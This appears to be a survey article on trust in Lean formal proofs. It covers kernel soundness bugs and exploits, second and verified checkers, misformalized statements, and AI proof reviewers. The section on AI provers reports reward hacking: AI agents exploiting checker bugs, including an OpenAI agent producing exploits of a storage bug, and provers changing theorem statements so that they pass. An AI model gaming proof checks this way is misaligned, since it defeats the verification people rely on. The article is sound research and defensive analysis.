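The storage bug came from an attempt to avoid repeating equality checks. The kernel often has to check whether two terms are equal by definition. Its method never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes fails to confirm that equal terms are equal. It may therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel stored terms it had found equal in a common group. After it had matched a with b and b with c, all three were in one group, so it also accepted a and c as equal.

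That new answer was true, but the kernel could now answer the same question differently at different times. Because of this, a specially constructed input produced a definition whose two parts did not match, which led to a proof of `False`. The repaired kernel stores a separate answer for each pair.

Faults in the runtime can have even less to do with the mathematics. The April 2026 kirancodes blog post *who watches the watchers* described a fault in Lean's file-reading code that could write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. This matters because a proof checker keeps its own data in the same memory.

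### The Trail of Bits finding

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. Its engineers had found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that the fault was not in the kernel.

Some functions in Lean have both a logical definition, which theorems are about, and a separate compiled version, which runs faster. The two should always agree, but they didn't for a function that extracts part of a string of text. When the requested part started at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty string and the compiled version returned the whole string. This made it possible to derive contradictory conclusions in Lean about the same text.

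The kernel accepted the compiled answer only because the proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and adds an axiom stating that the result is right. Here that axiom was false, so any statement could be proved from it. The command `#print axioms` listed the axiom beside the three standard ones, but the marks in the editor gave no warning. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within about three hours and the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

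### How much protection a second checker gives

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both accept the same bad proof with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If they share a tenth of their faults, the second checker accepts about a tenth of the bad proofs that the first accepts. The probability that both accept a bad proof is then about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if their faults were independent.

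Shared code makes c larger. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its author had carried over that part of the official kernel. Some of the programs on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and ranks Lean checkers, also have common ancestry. According to the Arena, sonanoda is an experimental variant of nanoda, whereas kiota's author wrote it from scratch. Separate authors can still make the same mistake, especially where the rules are intricate or the official code is the only full description of them. Bailey wrote nanoda separately, but it still accepted the false proof based on the faulty proposition test.

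The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that bad proofs arrive at random. It doesn't apply to a deliberate search for a bad proof that passes both checkers, because the search can look for a fault in each checker separately. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a fault in a given checker. Finding a fault in each then takes about 2,000 attempts on average. If a single proof can exploit both faults, the search needs those 2,000 attempts plus the work of combining the faults, rather than a million attempts. A third checker would add another 1,000 attempts instead of multiplying the total by 1,000.

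The Collatz disproof combined two faults in this way. The kernel ignored part of the input, which could therefore contain whatever the other checker would accept. Faults do not always combine so easily, and even an extra 1,000 attempts may be a real obstacle, but the protection grows much more slowly than the multiplication suggests.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers have achieved much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found. People had set out to find those mistakes, so Paulson may still be right about false theorems that somebody sincerely believed. But the summer's record shows that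 a second checker often catches deliberate attacks, though it sometimes fails.

The Arena tries to make such failures rarer by running every checker on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks checkers by how few invalid proofs they accept before considering speed and completeness. The Lean developers added the Collatz exploit to the collection, so a new checker with the same bug will fail a test. In the current round, nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and the worst accepts six. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accept none. Because many of the tests come from known bugs, accepting none is good evidence that a checker avoids those bugs, but weaker evidence that it has no others.

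Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops when it detects memory corruption. Larger projects take more computation to check, and De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the current method does not scale to the largest libraries. One public repository already has more than 50 million lines, and some people are planning libraries of over a billion.

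### Smaller kernels and verified checkers

Paulson's remedy is to put less in the kernel. In HOL Light, another proof assistant, the kernel contains only a few basic rules, and users construct inductive types and recursive functions from them. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a false theorem because the kernel still checks every step. Systems like HOL Light also do not need to store complete proofs, because the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. De Moura sees stored proofs as an advantage because they let a separate program check the result in isolation.

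Lean's developers have adopted part of Paulson's approach. Breitner wrote a tool, lean-inductive-models, that constructs all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that these constructions behave as they should. It also rejected both exploits of the storage bug. Separately, the developers are simplifying the kernel's rules to make checkers easier to write.

A verified checker comes with a proof about its own code. The longest-running such project for Lean is lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. Carneiro reports that it can check all of Mathlib, takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel, and has a correctness proof for some of its parts. Work on that proof had already uncovered one soundness bug before the Collatz disproof appeared. The bug behind the disproof was in the handling of inductive types, which the proof did not yet cover. De Moura believes that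 completing the proof would have exposed the mistake. In December 2026, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

Breitner did not want to wait, so on July 30 he asked Claude to build a modified nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have shown that individual proofs were correct, but not that the checker was always right. The program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. The next checker, con-leche, has a proof that covers every input. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

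The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and the terms of a type as members of its set. `False` corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the proof guarantees that they can all be interpreted this way at once. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker as a source of false theorems. It does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, and in the Arena con-leche gives no verdict on six of the 150 valid ones. It is fast enough to check Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

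The guarantee still has assumptions:

- **Set theory is consistent.** Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- **The official kernel was right about con-leche's proof.** The proof is itself a Lean proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden a gap.
- **The theorem about con-leche says what its authors meant.** Someone has to read the definition of "consistent" and the description of the checker.
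- **The compiler, runtime and hardware work.** The proof is about con-leche's source code, whereas the computer runs the compiled version.

Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are different from con-leche's and are unlikely to have the same fault, so running both checkers protects against faults in these tools. It adds no protection against an error in the assumptions behind con-leche's proof, because con-ron relies on the same proof.

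Verifying the checker also changes the earlier arithmetic, because a search that can find a fault in any ordinary checker after enough attempts will never find one in a checker that has none.

### Whether AI provers look for bugs

Developers often train AI provers by rewarding them when a checker accepts their output. A proof that exploits a bug in the checker would earn the same reward as a real one, so training could favour exploits, a problem known as reward hacking. Xena rejects as too simple the view that a Lean check provides little assurance because Lean has had soundness bugs and AI systems hack rewards. In December 2025, Rute gave examples of how AI-written proofs might mislead, from contradictory premises placed before the theorem to a true soundness bug. He said such tricks had been rare.

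A year later, the evidence still doesn't show AI systems attacking the kernel on their own. Breitner wrote on December 3, 2026 that he had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Breitner works on the checkers, so he would probably hear about a public case, but he might not hear about one that happened during a company's private training. An exploit that no checker detected would also look like an ordinary proof.

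AI systems can exploit bugs in proof checkers. After Selsam reported the storage bug, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits for it. The origin of the Collatz disproof is less clear. Kumar thinks the disproof appeared so soon after the nanoda report by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

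The incentive to exploit a kernel bug also depends on the task. Proving a routine lemma is almost certainly easier than finding a new bug, but finding one may be easier than proving a famous open problem. If the statement is false, an exploit is the only way to pass the check. The results that attract the most attention therefore most need several up-to-date checkers, at least one of them verified. Anyone who keeps the exported proof can also rerun it after each kernel fix, and it will fail if it relied on the bug that was fixed.

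## Does the formal statement say what the mathematician meant?

A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim it should express. Kevin Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example, and it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. A misformalization can also be true, and every kernel will then accept a valid proof of it.

### Why no kernel can detect a misformalization

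A kernel receives a formal statement and a proof but not the mathematician's sentence, so it cannot check whether the statement matches the sentence. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that a separate comparison program would not help, because it can only compare formal objects. Someone would first have to translate the sentence into a second formal statement, and that translation would need checking too. At some point, somebody has to judge whether a formal sentence and an informal one mean the same thing.

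Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a misleading formal statement to demonstrate the problem. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version instead required the two primes' sum minus the even number to equal 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in comparator accepted the proof, correctly, because the theorem is true, but it is not the Goldbach conjecture. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to only one of them.

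Kallel and El Louadi conclude that nobody can mechanise the comparison between the informal and formal statements, even in principle. Their argument rules out a formal proof that the two match, but not a useful opinion on whether they do. A language model can read both and judge, as a person does, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so a reader may still be able to work out what a particular sentence means, just as someone may still be able to prove that a particular program stops.

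### How statements go wrong

Some statements have assumptions that can never hold together. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* start from the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Suppose the formal version has the wrong second assumption:

```
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h4 : p = 4) : Odd p
```

No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous.

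A real project can come close to this without a contradiction. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a random process that moves by an amount X at each step. The theorem requires the average of X, given everything known before the step, to be zero. An early formal version also required X itself to be known before the step. A quantity that is already known equals its own average, so X had to be zero every time. The assumptions could all be true at once, but only for a process that never moves.

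A definition can also differ from the usual one. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean repository of the same name, hosted by Google DeepMind, that contains statements of open and solved problems. One of the repository's definitions was meant to pick out polynomials with odd coefficients, but it required an odd coefficient at every power of x. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition until someone limited it to powers up to the degree.

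When a formal statement lacks a hypothesis, it is often one that mathematicians leave unsaid. A common form of the extreme value theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) points out that a literal Lean translation is false, because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum.

Leaving out a hypothesis can also produce a more general theorem that is still true. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, cite a linear-algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the result holds without it because, by the axiom of choice, every subspace has a complement. A proof of the Lean version would therefore also prove the exercise, even though the two statements differ.

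An extra hypothesis narrows the cases a theorem covers. The formal version of Problem 124, from a list of questions by Paul Erdős, accidentally included one. The AI system Aristotle found a proof that did not use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that even without this hypothesis, the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle's proof turned out to be trivial.

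A theorem can also become weaker when "there is" and "for every" are swapped. The extreme value theorem says that there is one point x where the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the formal version lets x depend on y, choosing x = y proves it immediately. Kallel and El Louadi describe a less obvious case from Flyspeck, the project that formalized the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. The intended result is that the density within a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for all packings, but the statement allowed a different c for each packing. Both versions imply that an infinite packing has density at most π/√18, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows. However, the weaker version doesn't give a single error bound that holds for every packing.

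Qiu and colleagues provisionally classified the faults in a collection of 110 mismatched statements from real Lean projects: 48 had the wrong assumptions or range of cases, 30 had a wrong formula or bound, 26 lacked a property or part of the conclusion, 22 involved the wrong object or concept, and eight had a quantifier error. Some statements had more than one fault.

### How often statements are wrong

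*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Formal Conjectures repository contained 3,604 statements on October 2, 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. This ratio is not an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and the count leaves out undiscovered mistakes. The ratio also depends on what people count. Firsching and colleagues give 7,559 statements, including more than 2,700 small tests and supporting facts, and 291 corrected misformalizations, or about four per 100.

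Firsching and colleagues got a better estimate by auditing a random sample of 100 statements from the part of the repository that excludes open problems. At least 14 did not match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

They also sorted the 291 corrected cases by cause:

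| Cause | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The formalizer mistranslated the source | Leaving out a hypothesis that the text contains | 140 |
| Lean's types or operations behave unexpectedly | Natural numbers include 0 | 103 |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | A question that is meant only for large numbers | 23 |
| The claim changed as later texts repeated it | "At most" disappears from a bound | 15 |
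| Lean reads an expression differently from its author | A misplaced bracket | 9 |
| The source contains a mathematical error | A missing upper bound makes the problem trivial | 1 |

In 39 of the cases, or 13%, the informal text was itself incomplete or wrong.

Browning and colleagues, including Buzzard, spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one, and the team then ran three AI audits on every file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers. For 11, they found mistakes in the formalization that the human reviewers had missed. For the other seven, the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption.

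The omissions in the papers were nearly all trivial. One theorem about random polynomials needs a degree of at least 3, and another result needs a set to be nonempty. An expert reader supplies such conditions without thinking, and none of the omissions undermines the results. The 11 formalization mistakes are more worrying, because they affect 22% of statements that had already passed expert review. The sample also favours easy cases. The team rated all 207 papers from the period on a five-point scale for how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. It formalized 36 of the 40 easiest and none from the two hardest levels.

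Sometimes the code does not attempt the main theorem. Xena counted roughly 38 such cases among the 290 formalizations (13%) in OpenAI's October 2026 release. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published while some of them were still unfinished. Other formalizations differ from their papers in detail. For example, Qiu and colleagues mention a manuscript about a hyperbolic group that requires a two-dimensional complex. The Lean version omits the dimension, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes.

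### How much a reader has to check

A reader who wants to know what a theorem means can ignore its proof. In OpenAI's earlier release of ten results in August 2026, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. However, the statements came with 218 new definitions, some of them for notions that have standard meanings. Experts have already reviewed Mathlib's definitions, but a reader has to compare each new definition with the usual meaning of the notion it defines. The project's records list the review as "agent-reviewed" and contain no mention of a human expert.

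One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups and the algebras built from them. Its formal statement takes up 223 lines and includes 22 local definitions. A critic soon claimed that the constructed groups failed a condition of the conjecture, an OpenAI mathematician disagreed, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi think the hardest part of the audit is determining whether the lemmas behind this condition apply to the actual groups. But the formal statement includes the condition in its standard form, so the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy it. A specialist still needs to examine the definitions.

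A formal statement can take far longer to read when Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. The Riemann hypothesis and its extensions took about twenty lines to state. Xena reports that a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups lies between these two. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state the theorem in ordinary language: every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families (the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type) or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Each family has a uniform description, but the sporadic groups have to be described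 one by one.

The company Axiom released a Lean proof in October 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) says that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those imported lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, and there are roughly 7,700 lines of proof for each of them. At 50 lines a page, the definitions would fill about 110 pages. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

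Software can help a reader find the lines to check. Qiu and colleagues give the example of Lean Atlas, which maps what a theorem depends on. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, it finds 227 items and selects 14 for a reader who wants to check the theorem's meaning. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes all their code.

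### Testing a statement before relying on it

Programmers test a function on inputs whose answers they know, and mathematicians can test a definition in the same way. If someone defines prime numbers, they should be able to prove in Lean that 7 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not. Formal Conjectures asks contributors to supply such tests with new definitions. Tests and general facts about definitions now make up 36% of its statements, and nearly all of these have proofs.

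The same approach works for much larger objects. Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each one has and that it is simple. These two facts identify a sporadic group, because no other finite simple group has the same number of elements. Höhn's constructions are separate from Tau Ceti's definitions, so someone could check Tau Ceti by proving that each pair of corresponding groups has the same structure. People could compare whole statements in a similar way. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) gives a human-written statement of the classification in an earlier version of Lean, with proofs omitted. If two people write a statement independently and someone proves the two versions equivalent in Lean, any remaining mistake must be in both.

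Trying to disprove the formal statement is another good test. If a theorem that everyone believes is disproved, its formal version is almost always wrong. AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures, and Firsching and colleagues find that the results mostly reveal misformalizations. An unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem is also suspicious, as Problem 124 shows.

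If a problem has only one numerical answer, but a prover can prove two different answers to its formal version, the translation is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on AI-translated competition problems and flagged 225 statements for which Lean accepted two different values. Two AI judges both called 17 of these statements faithful and changed their verdicts only after learning about the second answer.

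An author can rule out a vacuous theorem by giving an example that satisfies all its assumptions and having Lean check it. The example should be typical. For the random process that never moves, a process that is always zero would have passed the test, but a series of coin flips would have exposed the fault. Programs can also search for contradictions and counterexamples. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects with machine-checkable evidence. Half were axioms, all in one collection, that let a solver cite the result instead of proving it. Some defects appear more than once because the versions overlap. The search also found 79 counterexamples to supposed theorems.

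Translating the Lean statement back into prose lets a mathematician who doesn't read Lean compare it with the original claim. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a project in which one AI system wrote proofs and another translated the code back into prose. The translator should not see the original claim. Replacing informative definition names with neutral ones would make the test stricter, because the translator may guess the intended meaning from a name.

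### Fixing the statement before the proof

AI provers sometimes change a statement to make it easier to prove. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* left some provers out of its test because they often did this. Freezing the statement first prevents it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, describe a system that converts textbooks into Lean by writing all the statements first, then adding proofs while leaving the statements unchanged. It turned 479 pages into 153,853 lines of Lean. But while writing the statements, the system evaluates its edits by whether they reduce compilation errors, so it can freeze a statement that compiles but is wrong.

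A formal statement is safer when other people write and review it before anyone has a proof. The Formal Conjectures repository already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere when solutions to both appeared in 2026. Formal proofs then confirmed the solutions against those statements. OpenAI also used the repository's statement for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an external force. According to Firsching and colleagues, the company changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

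Bastounis and colleagues object that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. If they are right, the Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct, and a reader who wants to learn or reuse that argument has to check it separately. The theorem doesn't depend on the written argument, however, because Lean checked a complete proof of a statement that others had written.

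### Reviewing statements with people and models

The *Annals* audits suggest that people and AI models catch different mistakes. The models found 11 faulty formalizations that expert reviewers had passed, and the reviewers had already caught slips in two other papers. Each model was instructed to compare the Lean file with the paper, try special cases and look for an easy proof or disproof. People reviewed the findings before changing anything.

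Qiu and colleagues tested how well six models could judge by reading alone whether formal statements matched the original claims. The models received 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, along with the relevant definitions and the original claims. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, judging 83% correctly. With a short prompt, it missed 19% of the mismatched statements, and 12% of its flags were false alarms. A prompt that asked for a structured comparison reduced the misses to 7% but raised the false alarms to 28% of flags. The second prompt is better for a first screening if people have time to check the flags, because a miss can leave a false claim in circulation. The scores may be somewhat too high, since another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and people decided only the cases where it was unsure.

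### Whether a deep proof supports its definitions

Buzzard argues that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom's code proves the statement. Wrong definitions usually make a theorem false, and a sound checker rejects any proof of a false theorem. The proof is therefore evidence for the definitions, even though it takes them for granted.

The argument is very strong for the sporadic groups. Suppose that each of the 26 sporadic entries in the formal list defines a single group, and that the definitions of the infinite families are right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is in the list. The 26 real sporadic groups don't belong to any infinite family, so they must be the groups defined by the 26 sporadic entries. If one entry defined the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof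 therefore shows that all 26 definitions are right, except that some names might be swapped.

The argument does not apply to the definitions of the infinite families. If the definition of "Lie type" were too broad, it could include a sporadic group, or even every simple group, and the theorem would be easier to prove. The theorem would also be easier to prove if the definition of "simple" left out some groups. A reviewer with limited time should therefore read the definition of Lie type before those of the sporadic groups.

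The form of the proof is some evidence against such a loophole. Cureton and colleagues followed the original published proof, found a problem in one of its arguments and had to use a different one. This would be surprising if the definitions had made the theorem trivial, although the agents were following a plan and may not have looked for shortcuts. The *Annals* statements have been tested more openly. By October 2, 2026, AI systems from several teams had proved 40 of the 50, and nobody had reported a new misformalization since the statements were released.

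Buzzard's argument is much weaker for theorems that say something exists. To disprove Connes's conjecture, for example, someone has to find groups with certain properties. If a definition makes one of these properties too easy to satisfy, a proof may succeed because of that mistake.

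## How well do AI reviewers find errors?

More than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code, and scientific papers almost never come with a formal proof. Such work has to be checked by reading, and language models increasingly do this. Like human reviewers, they can miss real errors or raise false alarms. A model can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by approving everything, so each rate means little without the other.

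### From one verdict to many small checks

The simplest method is to give a model the whole proof and ask whether it is correct. Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, describes asking an AI system to check his students' proof of a formula for numerical integration. It approved the proof at once and congratulated him. The verdict may have been right, but he had no reason to believe it, and the quick approval made him suspicious. He told the system to follow the algebra step by step, and it produced a detailed check that greatly sped up his own review.

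A model that solves problems well may still grade proofs poorly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy. Long proofs are harder to grade because models tend to get worse as their input grows.

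Their remedy is to have a model rewrite the proof as a series of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and a short argument. The model then checks each block separately. It takes the conclusions of earlier blocks as given, but has to confirm that their premises hold wherever the argument uses those conclusions. In one olympiad proof, a lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma wrongly treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easy to see once the exact premise is written next to the conclusion.

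Rewriting a proof into blocks can introduce errors, so one further step compares the blocks with the original, and another identifies which reported problems are serious. On 200 AI-written competition proofs, checking by blocks and grading the whole proof both found around 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, checking by blocks did clearly better.

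Because a model's answers vary, people can also run an AI reviewer several times on the same proof. If a single objection is enough to reject the proof, more runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. After ten runs, a person would have about 100 possible problems to check, with an average of one critical error among them and a 35% chance that no run found any. Taking a vote among the runs reduces false alarms, but it also discards an error that only one run noticed.

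### OSVerify

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that checking a specific accusation is easier than searching a whole proof for something wrong. Their system, OSVerify, separates the two tasks:

1. **Divide.** A model splits the proof into two parts and splits each part again, unless a part is too simple. Together with the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
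2. **Propose.** For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It names the step and explains why the error would break the proof. It can see the full problem and proof throughout.
3. **Validate.** A separate call receives the problem, the proof and one proposed error, and labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. **Decide.** The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

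The proposer can list many suspected errors that turn out not to be real, because the validator filters the list. But the validator cannot recover an error that the proposer left out.

Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, and discarding one is a serious loss. Nie and colleagues therefore first limit the share of valid proofs that are rejected, then try to reject as many wrong proofs as possible within that limit.

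They also trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. They labeled every error proposed in a valid proof as one to dismiss. For invalid proofs, a model with access to a reference solution voted five times on whether each proposed error was substantial, and the error counted as substantial only if at least three votes agreed. During training, the validator judged each example eight times and received a reward for each correct verdict. Training made a response more likely if its reward was above the average of the eight.

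The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method missed when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. All three methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Nie and colleagues chose this relatively weak model to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably.

| Test set | Wrong / valid proofs | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
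|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 58 / 50 | 62% missed | 30% missed | 10% missed |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 / 37 | 31% missed | 15% missed | 17% missed |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 / 35 | 64% missed | 42% missed | 38% missed |

Suppose one in ten AI-written research proofs is valid. With no filter, an expert would read ten proofs for each valid one. At the FirstProof-Eval rates, the expert would read about 7.1 after filtering by voting, and about 5.0 after filtering by OSVerify without the extra training.

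Raising the number of votes on the whole proof from 16 to 64 left the catch rate on Putnam100 at about 40%, because extra votes measure the model's usual verdict more precisely without changing it. A better search for errors does help. When Nie and colleagues passed errors flagged by Barkallah and colleagues' block-by-block method to OSVerify's validator, the miss rate on Hard2Verify fell to about 6%.

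These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. The 5% limit also allows only one false alarm among the 35 valid research proofs. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam proofs. OSVerify without the extra training then rejected two of the 50 valid proofs and caught 45 of the 58 wrong ones. Voting could not reject any proofs, because all 16 votes had gone against at least two of the 100 valid proofs used to set the threshold.

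Even expert labels can be wrong. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify and found that five of the 42 solutions labelled valid were not. One of the five, about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, contained the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. If the top half of a square is one rectangle and the bottom half is two smaller squares, the cut between the small squares stops halfway.

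Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in its area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. This is strong evidence that the system finds real errors, but Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it also raised.

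### How many errors reviewers miss in papers

SPOT, a benchmark from 2025, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that the authors acknowledged. The best system in the original study found 21.1% of the errors. Jayaram and colleagues later tested Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on SPOT's 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, which come from 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request. PAT, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7% with the same model. With a single request, Gemini accepted a false claim in a paper on Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

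Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from a change in grading. The original grader required exact keyword matches, whereas the new one accepts any logically equivalent description of the error. People checked the new grader's decisions.

Acknowledged errors are scarce, so most tests use planted ones. The newest test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They included flipped signs, percentages that add up to more than 100, and citations that reverse what the cited paper found. The test covered 12 reviewers, including the team's own Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves the cited papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best reviewer in that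 test was OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims.

| Test | Sample | Reviewer | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues | 26 papers, 29 acknowledged errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 45% |
| | | PAT | 10% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 papers, 177 planted errors | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 39% |
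| | | Skepthical | 29% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 papers, 180 planted errors | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 19% |
| | | Skepthical | 23% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers with planted errors | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 28% |

The share of errors a model misses depends heavily on the instructions and the kind of error. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked models for a referee report in a single sentence, GPT-5.5 missed 40% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 missed 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 88%. Detailed instructions cut Gemini's miss rate to 63%. The same model missed 45% of the errors in the SPOT papers.

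Instructions also affect whether a model uses its tools. Claude Code could run Python in both configurations. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote no scripts and missed 71% of the errors when given the one-sentence request, but wrote 21 scripts and missed 39% when given detailed instructions. It could also look up the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, missed 53% of the false citations in astrophysics, while every other reviewer missed at least 73%. Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models' built-in knowledge of that literature was better.

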